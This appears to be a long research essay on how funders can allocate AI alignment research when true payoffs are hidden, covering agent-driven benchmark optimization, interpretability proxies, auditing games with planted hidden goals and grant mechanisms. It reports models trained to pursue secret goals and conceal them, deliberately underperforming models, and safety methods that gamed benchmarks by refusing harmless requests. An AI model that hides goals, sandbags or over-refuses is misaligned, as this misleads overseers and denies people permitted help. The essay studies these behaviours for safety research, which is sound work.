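For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent went through the same steps:

1. It read a shared survey of earlier work and the results so far.
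2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent started again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

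share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on larger models and in most simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. But the models became worse at following precise instructions in every case, by around 10 points or more for five of the failures. None of these drops triggered a rejection, because the tests could reliably detect only falls of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

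Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams that optimized only one.

| Benchmark optimized | Share of the gap closed on it | Effect on benchmarks the team didn't optimize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap closed |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | average change close to zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | average change close to zero |
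| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | average change close to zero |

(The first row shows the winning method. The other three, which test whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, show the best method of the typical agent.)

The agents made large improvements that were specific to one test. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the methods that achieved most of the possible improvement often did so by making the model refuse harmless requests too, which only a separate check revealed. A funder who saw a single benchmark rise by 70 percent of the possible amount could not have told from that score whether the model was safer.

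### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety. They covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison favors the agents in several ways. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts for each failure, so some of its lead is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, which might have changed if the researchers had been allowed a second attempt. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that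 researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

In a more informative test, 30 new runs started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that human direction adds little on problems like these, where feedback is already in place. This result is not evidence about problems without benchmarks. Models were poor judges of research proposals in the *TASTE* results, which is a reason to expect automation to spread more slowly on those problems.

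### What cheap research does to other agendas

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that train the models, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Making this kind of work cheaper could move resources toward measurable agendas or away from them.

Suppose one grant buys 0.5 units of true payoff from M or 1.0 from H, and automation then makes work on M ten times cheaper. The same grant now buys 5.0 units from M, so the allocator should prefer M as long as M has useful problems left to solve.

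However, useful M problems may run out. Suppose the allocator spends half of a $10 million budget on M and has no use for more M work than that. Automation cuts the cost of that work from $5 million to $0.5 million, which frees $4.5 million for H. The study by Chen and colleagues contains slight evidence of diminishing returns. They took methods from different places in the rankings and audited the resulting models in open-ended conversations, scoring misbehavior from 1 to 10. For hidden instructions, the score was 7.8 for a method near the bottom, 2.5 for one in the middle, and 2.1 for the top-ranked method. Scores for deception followed much the same pattern. The question remains open because they checked only four methods for each of these two failures.

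The direction in which resources move also depends on whether the allocator counts results or estimates their value. An agenda on which people still work by hand can't match the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, so to an allocator who counts results it would seem to be falling behind even if its value hadn't changed. An allocator who relies on raw proxy readings would also become more confident in M, since M would have far more of them.

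Freeing money doesn't automatically lead to more work on H, either, because people who are good at improving benchmark scores may not be good at problems where nobody knows what to measure. Training them takes time that the allocator may not have.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Under this plan, a good new benchmark is worth much more than before because agents can do thousands of hours of cheap research on the problem it measures. People might therefore put more effort into making hard-to-measure agendas measurable. But failures that are new, rare or too minor to notice in today's models would still lack benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues list such failures first among the dangers of their approach. They also worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capabilities,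 where feedback is easier to get.

The agents also explored a narrow range of methods, so even hundreds of experiments may cover only a small area. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed the same published approach. In a test on efforts to get around safeguards, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

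### Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether this kind of feedback is good for their field. Much of their recent work has used sparse autoencoders. A language model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry has a single, understandable meaning.

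Researchers can immediately calculate how many dictionary entries the sum uses and how much it differs from the original list (the reconstruction error). A better design reduces the error without using more entries. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how these numbers guided their team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In hindsight, they think they made significant tactical errors. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the dictionary to be useful, and a perfect reconstruction was never likely.

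The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a model also went badly. But the method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful but deserved less effort than the field was putting into them.

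Some people doubted the numbers at the time. In July 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out that replacing part of a model's activity with the best available reconstruction usually made the model perform only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported this drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that researchers didn't yet know how to evaluate the quality of a sparse autoencoder. So at least some researchers knew the measure was poor but kept using it, presumably because they had nothing better that was as quick.

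Researchers also can't safely judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of statistical comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes similar failures in interpretability research. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, which have no learned behavior to explain.

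In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the popularity of sparse autoencoders to earlier measurements. Researchers first studied individual neurons directly. In one 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Findings like this persuaded many researchers that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that they had to untangle a network before studying it. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks these researchers misread the evidence. Preliminary audits using better tools and a newer model suggest that about 90 percent of what Cammarata calls neuron poles have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

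If Cammarata is right, researchers behaved like a greedy learner that gives up on a good arm after a few bad pulls. They abandoned the direct approach because early instruments gave low readings, and after most of them moved on, few were left to check whether better instruments would give higher readings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Nanda and colleagues still considered near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach in 2025.

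### Proxy tasks and the two-week rule

DeepMind's team responded to its experience by changing what it measures. It now recommends "proxy tasks", which give objective results on today's models and should indicate progress toward something that matters for transformative AI. Nanda and colleagues suggest choosing a task by asking whether success would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. Lower reconstruction error does not meet this standard. Better candidates are discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model and stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers partly did the latter with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

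They warn that people can also optimize proxy tasks too hard. A lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie would do well on a benchmark but miss a more careful model. They recommend regularly asking how results on the task could improve without progress toward the goal, and changing the task if that happens.

The team also limits exploration. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is. Researchers following their curiosity can extend the period only once without having found a proxy task.

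The cost of this rule depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose that a good direction produces some encouraging sign in any two-week period with the probability in the first column. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance of a sign in two weeks | Good directions that survive one check | With one extension | With six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | almost 100% |
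| 20% | 20% | 36% | 94% |

The rule does little harm where feedback is fast, but where it is slow, one check eliminates four good ideas out of five. Nanda and colleagues allow for this to some extent. They recommend longer periods for work with slower results, such as designing new architectures, and a researcher whose approach fails can try another approach to the same problem. They have the impression that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas, and those researchers can also use the two weeks to decide consciously whether to continue.

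### Curiosity and the pull of the metric

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the kind of reasoning behind this approach. Ngo argued that when scientists have to explain in advance how their work will have an impact, they turn away from the open-ended curiosity behind many of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo later clarified that the objection was aimed mainly at other parts of AI safety, which Ngo considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability. Ngo also sees a precedent in AI research, where researchers first tried to understand thinking, then set that aside with deep learning to improve more legible metrics.

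This precedent seems to support both sides. Pursuing metrics produced systems that nobody fully understands, which Ngo regrets, but these systems are also far more capable than those from earlier research. One person replied to Ngo that the great majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work, and another that curiosity had also driven the AI progress that made the world more dangerous. Newton and Darwin are also famous because they succeeded, and histories of science rarely count the equally curious people who found nothing. An allocator would need to know how many there were to judge curiosity as a policy.

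A critic writing in 2026 called pragmatic interpretability a trap. Looking inside models takes extra resources, and others judge the results against simpler methods that only examine outputs. If success means improving a safety metric, only work that beats those methods survives, even if it teaches nobody anything about how models work. The critic's example was a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit that the description may include things that aren't there, and nobody can trace which part of the activity produced it. Such a tool might improve a metric for a while without adding to anyone's understanding, then fail as a monitor when it mattered. The critic wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

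DeepMind's team partially answers the critic by allowing a proxy task to be a prediction. Researchers who think they understand a behavior can predict what will happen when they change part of the model, then make the change. This tests their understanding without requiring their method to beat a simpler one. The critic fears that funders would in practice favor work that improves a metric, because two such improvements are easier to compare than two insights. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model somewhat supports that fear. Still, when a simple method does perform better, an allocator who cares about the outcome should want to use it, and Nanda and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first.

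The small interpretability team that Jack Lindsey heads at Anthropic takes a different approach. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team starts with an interesting question and tries one tool after another until it works out what is going on. It is wary of relying on objective tasks during this search, but uses one to check the finding at the end. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this kind of work and think it has good reasons to relax their rules, but they doubt that most other researchers have such reasons.

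Yet Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved toward work with nearer-term results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. In the year before the update, it shifted substantially toward research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic science.

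Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading it may miss more. After incidents like the attack by Claude Mythos 5, investigators also want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Neither reason depends on these problems being easier to measure. Two leading teams have reported a shift toward quicker payoffs, DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026. The theory of proxies would predict this shift, but a growing need for practical tools would also have produced it.

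### People and money

Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. They answer the charge of chasing quick wins by arguing that curiosity-driven research is already over-represented, because many interpretability researchers enjoy it most. If so, a push toward measurable work would correct an existing imbalance, and an allocator would have to estimate two opposing biases, one from the proxy and one from researchers' taste. Taste may not be the only such influence. One critic of the field thought that deference to its leading figures had kept reverse-engineering dominant for years.

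In a review of AI safety research, *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking networks apart to see how they work. *Other interpretability* estimates 30 to 60 for a mixed group that includes the pragmatic approach. By these estimates, the first group was about two to seven times as large, which fits the claim that the field leans toward understanding for its own sake. But the categories are loose, the figures describe a single moment, and a headcount can't show what the right balance would be.

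None of this evidence tracks how alignment funding has moved between agendas. It consists of results from other fields, one group's stated reasons for choosing its problems, and accounts by teams that changed direction. A direct measurement would start from grant records and compare agendas that gained a benchmark with similar ones that didn't:

effect of the benchmark = change in funding share of agendas that gained one − change for similar agendas that didn't

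If agendas with a new benchmark went from 10 to 16 percent of funding, for instance, and those without one went from 10 to 9 percent, the estimate would be 7 percentage points. Agendas that are similar enough to compare are hard to find. Budish and colleagues could use drug approval rules, which allowed surrogate endpoints for some cancers and not others. Alignment researchers choose where to build benchmarks, and they may well choose agendas that were about to grow anyway.

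## Ways to allocate research when the payoff is hidden

A funder who distrusts proxies can look for evidence about the true payoff, or can spread the money so that a wrong guess wastes less of it. Both approaches involve backing several agendas at once, so they look alike from outside, but only evidence gives the funder a reason to change the division later.

| Proposal | Evidence about the true payoff | Main cost |
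| --- | --- | --- |
| Even split or reserved share | none | money for agendas that may be worthless |
| Grant lottery | a little, about the effect of funding | whatever reviewers know about which good applications are best |
| Experiments with a planted goal | some, about methods that work on today's models | building models realistic enough to learn from |
| Several proxies, some withheld | none directly, though they expose bad proxies | tests that researchers can't use to improve their work |
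| Retroactive funding | none until somebody can judge the work | money tied up for years |
| Reciprocal scoring | none, since it collects existing opinions | forecasters' time |
| Smaller steps between models | some, about each new generation | slower growth in AI capabilities |

### Splitting the budget

In the two-world example, where the signals never show which agenda works, an even split limits the worst-case loss to T/2, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes an imaginary epidemic with the same structure. Everyone catches a disease that kills anyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives each treatment to half the population, half survive. If it gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives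 or everyone dies. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

When the allocator understands one option better than the other, the split should usually be uneven. Manski uses the minimax-regret rule, which picks the division whose largest possible loss is smallest. If agenda M has a known payoff W, and agenda H's payoff lies somewhere between L and U, with W in between, the rule gives

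share for H = (U − W) / (U − L)

Based on the earlier readings, H could be worth anything from −0.50 to 1.10. If M's reading of 0.45 is exact, H's share of the funding is 0.65/1.60, or 41 percent. The loss then can't exceed 0.39 a round, compared with 0.65 for funding only M and 0.95 for funding only H. If the proxy can only underestimate value, H is worth at least 0.30 and its share rises to 81 percent.

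Manski's rule can also adapt as results come in. In one example, a school district knows that students complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under its current curriculum. It knows nothing about a new program, under which the average could be anything from 0 to 4 years. The rule puts 32.5 percent of students in the program. Each year's results narrow the range, and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. An alignment funder starts in a similar position but gets no yearly results, so H's share would stay at 41 percent until transformative AI arrived.

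All these figures assume that half the money buys half the benefit. That holds in the epidemic because each patient lives or dies separately. Manski warns that diversification may not work where people's outcomes are linked, as with carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. Transformative AI also links people's outcomes. If making it safe takes 60 percent of the budget on the right agenda, an even split fails in both worlds, while backing a single agenda succeeds in one of them. If half the budget achieves 80 percent of the benefit, an even split loses only 0.2 a round instead of 0.5. So a funder needs some idea of how each agenda's returns change with funding before calling an even split safe.

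A good prior reduces the need to split the budget. The funder who was 80 percent confident in interpretability did better on average by always funding it. Each tenth of the budget that this funder moves to scalable oversight adds 0.6 to the expected regret over ten rounds and reduces the worst-case regret by 1. A reserve can reasonably be seen as insurance against a mistaken prior, and a funder can choose how large to make it.

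Equal shares have some mathematical support when the allocator has no useful prior. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that if uncertainty is high and similar for every option, dividing money equally comes close to maximizing the lowest expected value. Doing nothing is only one of the options, so deep uncertainty isn't a reason to stop funding. In practice, the shares depend on how someone lists the options. If interpretability is one of eight agendas, it gets 12.5 percent. If its researchers persuade the funder to count it as three agendas, the list grows to ten and it gets 30 percent.

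### Reserved shares and grant lotteries

A funder could set aside a fixed share, say 20 percent, for agendas that score badly on the usual proxies. If M is worth 0.5 a round and H is worth 1.0, moving that share from M to H gains 0.1 a round. If H turns out to be worthless, the move loses 0.1 a round. The reserve also keeps some people working on H who can review proposals and help the agenda expand if somebody finds a way to measure it. The funder would have to exempt these projects from two-week check-ins and similar rules, or most would end before showing results.

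Bad research also scores badly, so once a reserve exists, any group with weak results can describe its work as hard to measure. The funder must then rely on reviewers again to distinguish bad research from good research that is hard to measure. The funder could ask applicants to name the effect that the proxies don't measure and explain why they don't. That would remove some weak applications, but a persuasive explanation isn't evidence that the effect exists.

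Lotteries spare reviewers from choosing among applications that are all good enough to fund, which is the choice they make worst. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, the academy's fellows have checked each application against a quality threshold, and a random draw has picked the winners from the roughly 60 percent that pass. This saves assessors' time, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. Applications grew from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and the first three years were too short to assess the research.

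The NIH evidence supports a lottery among the top proposals, since reviewers' scores did little to rank them. But when reviewers do have useful information about the top proposals, a lottery ignores it.

A lottery also doesn't protect agendas that are hard to measure, because reviewers still use proxies to decide which applications pass the threshold. If M and H submit equal numbers of applications, and 70 percent of M's pass but only 35 percent of H's, then H gets a third of the grants on average. Separate draws for each agenda would prevent this, but the funder would have to decide how many grants to assign to each draw, which is the original allocation problem.

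A lottery assigns funding at random, so its data meet the unconfoundedness condition, which ordinary grant records fail. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one for shortlisted applicants in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared the output of winners and losers. But research output is a proxy, so a study of this kind can measure the effect of funding on output but not the value of that output.

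### Experiments with a planted goal

Researchers can get a true answer about a hidden fault if they put the fault there themselves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this in an auditing game, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The game had three steps:

1. One team trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, pleasing the automated raters that developers use in training, and then trained it not to reveal this.
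2. Four other teams, who did not know the goal, investigated the model.
3. The organizers compared the teams' answers with the goal they had planted.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. It also cites a game in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can start afresh as often as necessary. A single agent found the goal planted by Marks and colleagues 13 percent of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early guesses, and the rate rose to 42 percent when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Repeated runs also let an allocator measure what a method contributes:

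value of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

This resembles the revealing project in the two-world example, because it shows within weeks whether a line of research has produced something that finds hidden goals.

Sheshadri and colleagues made such comparisons on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only use ordinary conversation. It succeeded 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

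Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse. Sparse autoencoders raised the success rate for one behavior, a bias against AI regulation, from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on one type of model, but two prompting tools reached 15 in 16. An allocator who took these results at face value would move money from interpretability to better prompting. The results from Anthropic's agents suggest the opposite, since interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning their game.

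The method of planting mattered at least as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### From planted goals to natural ones

If the training recipe can change success rates this much, an allocator needs to know which recipe produces faults most like those that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about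 another model's internal activity.

The oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 percent when Szablewski and colleagues added the quirk to the data for a normal training stage, which is probably closer to how accidental faults arise. This suggests that many auditing games are too easy.

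*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behavior may damage the rest of the model, which can make the behavior too hard to find. In 80 published models with a hidden decision rule, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86 percent of the original model's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their general ability. Where they recovered most, one interpretability tool also became better at revealing the rule. Crude planting can therefore make a behavior harder to find as well as easier, so an allocator can't simply discount every success by a fixed amount.

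In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behavior that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked through a model's responses for something odd, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

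Each experiment of this kind shows whether a particular edit changes the behavior, so it supplies a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave such questions to AI agents, with and without three tools that read internal activity. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped here, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of agents.

They suggest this is because a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place, while the cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output contained both the cause and the behavior but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered.

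This is the best available evidence on whether success in auditing games carries over, and it is discouraging for these tools. It isn't conclusive about hidden goals, because most of the behaviors were local oddities caused by something removable in the prompt, whereas a goal might influence a model in every conversation. The researchers also let the agents read the model's activity but not alter it, since altering it would have come close to running the experiment.

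How much an allocator should learn from a game depends on how often a tool that would fail on natural goals wins anyway. The next table starts from even odds that a tool would work on them. (The win rates are invented.)

| Assumption about the game | Working tool wins | Useless tool wins | Chance the tool works, after a win | After a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted goals resemble natural ones | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
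| Planted goals are easier to find | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| They are easier, but planting damages some models | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

A loss in an easy game is far more informative than a win, much as Christiano said of early tests in general. Damage to the models makes even a loss less informative. An allocator may therefore learn more by funding more realistic planted models than by funding another tool. Tests on natural behavior are also cheap, and Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost $1 to $2 each.

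Auditing games also cover only agendas with methods that researchers can try on current models, which leaves out most conceptual work. Each new game gives interpretability another result, and a funder who forgets this will favor measurable agendas even more while trying to correct for a bias toward them.

### Checking the proxies

If an allocator must use proxies, it can at least make them harder to improve without real progress. Using several at once helps, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Keeping some tests away from the researchers helps further, because then nobody can tune a method to them. The allocator can compare the two kinds:

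test-specific gain = gain on the open tests − gain on the withheld tests

If a method gains 14 points on the open tests and 3 on the withheld ones, about 11 points probably came from fitting the open tests.

Researchers don't always have enough tests to reserve some for evaluation. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. But Anthropic used the same auditing game to develop and test its agents, and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

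A withheld test also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If 20 methods have no real effect and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will seem to gain about 9 points on average. The best of 100 will seem to gain over 12. An allocator should therefore run withheld tests only on a few finalists and tell the researchers as little as possible about the results.

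An allocator should drop proxies that no longer track the goal. To identify them, it has to compare them with a measure closer to the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for their tools. They first judged whether a tool's output contained clues to the hidden behavior, then checked whether an agent with the tool found the behavior more often. Often it didn't, because the agents ignored useful tools or followed false leads from noisy ones. One tool that was supposed to make the models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and cut the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

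A funder who can afford only some of these deeper checks can choose among them with Lee and Kosorok's rule for deciding which true outcomes to obtain. In their tests on video recommendation data, accounting for the uncertainty left by the proxy helped most when the budget for true outcomes was moderate.

These precautions prevent researchers from learning from the withheld tests. They also don't fix a blind spot that all the tests share. They can't be used for an agenda with no benchmark, because the allocator has nothing to withhold or retire.

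### Paying once the value is visible

Under retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay later for work that turns out to be valuable. Researchers need money now, so they can sell impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the future payment. Investors who think the funder has overlooked a good agenda can buy its certificates cheaply. This approach is attractive because the reward depends on what people know later, so nobody has to trust today's proxies.

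The price of a certificate would depend on more than the value of the work:

price = chance the work is valuable × chance a judge recognizes it × chance somebody pays × prize

If an agenda has a 10 percent chance of deserving a $50 million prize, its certificate is worth $5 million when correct judgment and payment are certain, ignoring interest and prizes mistakenly awarded to worthless work. If judgment and payment each have only a 50 percent chance, the certificate is worth $1.25 million. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return over eight years will pay less than half of that $1.25 million.

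For alignment, both middle terms are doubtful. If transformative AI goes badly, there may be nobody left to pay, or money may no longer matter. If it goes well, judges will still see one outcome for all the agendas together. A judge today couldn't settle what certificates for RLHF are worth, for example. If judges rewarded worthless work as often as valuable work, certificates for good and bad agendas would have the same price. Until the payment date, investors would have to base their trades on papers, benchmarks and expert opinion, just as funders base their decisions on them now.

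Another flaw of certificates is that their price can't fall below zero, even when the research does harm. A project that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm is worth nothing on average. Its certificate pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so investors would value it at 5.

The idea works better for payoffs that people can judge soon. A funder could promise in 2027 to pay in 2029 for the methods investigators had found most useful in real incidents. It would then see some results while it still had grants to make, though again mainly for agendas whose products people can use on current models.

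### Forecasting the experts

People will know more about today's research in a few years, even if they don't know its true payoff. A funder could appoint a panel to review its 2027 grants in 2032 and pay forecasters now to predict the verdicts. The forecasts would give the funder some of the panel's hindsight early, but both the panel and the forecasters can be wrong. If the panel is right 70 percent of the time, and forecasters predict its verdict correctly 80 percent of the time regardless of whether the verdict is right, the forecasts are right 62 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

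Reciprocal scoring removes the wait. Forecasters earn their reward by predicting what other forecasters say about the same question. A simple version would be

score = −(own forecast − middle forecast of the others)²

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. The method can also handle questions that no later event can resolve, such as what would have happened if nobody had pursued an agenda.

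Some experimental evidence supports reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to different methods. Those using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using it for long-range scenarios and for judging how much different measures would reduce a risk. They say the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

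The score doesn't depend on the true answer. Suppose every expert thinks an agenda has a 60 percent chance of helping, but the evidence supports only 20 percent. They all predict 60 and all get a perfect score, while a researcher with an unpublished result that justifies the lower figure would lose 0.16 points by reporting it. Forecasters in the 2021 experiment could be accurate because they had good reason to expect sensible answers from one another. Experts judging alignment proposals have less reason to expect this, given how little the experts in *TASTE* agreed.

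Reciprocal scoring takes few resources to run, and it gives experts a reason to think carefully instead of promoting their own field. An allocator could use it to find out what informed people believe, but it can't correct a mistaken belief they share.

### Smaller steps between models

The proposals so far treat the timing of the payoff as fixed. AI developers could change it by increasing capability in smaller steps, so that allocators see outcomes from each generation while they still have decisions to make.

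If transformative AI is 12 units of capability away and each new model advances by four units, allocators see two intermediate models before the last jump. With steps of one unit, they see 11, and the last jump is a quarter as large. More generations also make it easier to check whether a proxy stays linked to real behavior as models improve.

Small steps could even help agendas without benchmarks. A theorist can write down in advance what should happen when a model gains some new ability, and others can check the prediction after the release. Someone guessing at even odds would get two out of two predictions right a quarter of the time, but would get nine or more out of 11 right only about 3 percent of the time, so a good record over many releases is some evidence that the theorist is doing better than guessing.

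Whether this also makes AI safer depends on how the danger grows with the size of a step. Suppose a one-unit step has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster.

| How the danger grows | One step of four units | Four steps of one unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to the size of the step | 4% | about 4% |
| With the square of the size | 16% | about 4% |

The second row is plausible if people notice small failures and fix them before the next step. The first row fits a danger that arises at a threshold, such as the point where a model can first hide its aims from its developers. Smaller steps don't remove the threshold, because one of them still has to cross it, but they may make the crossing easier to recognize.

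More generations don't separate the agendas' contributions, either. To separate them, developers would still have to train versions with and without a particular method and pay for the extra training every time.

The biggest drawback of small steps is delay. If each generation needs six months of study, 12 steps take six years and three steps take 18 months. A company that goes slowly alone loses customers to its competitors and may soon no longer be building the most capable models, so its caution would have little effect on the systems that matter. Small steps therefore probably require an agreement among developers or pressure from governments. A research funder controls neither, but it can pay for the audits, advance predictions and training comparisons that would let people learn more from each release, whatever the size of the steps.
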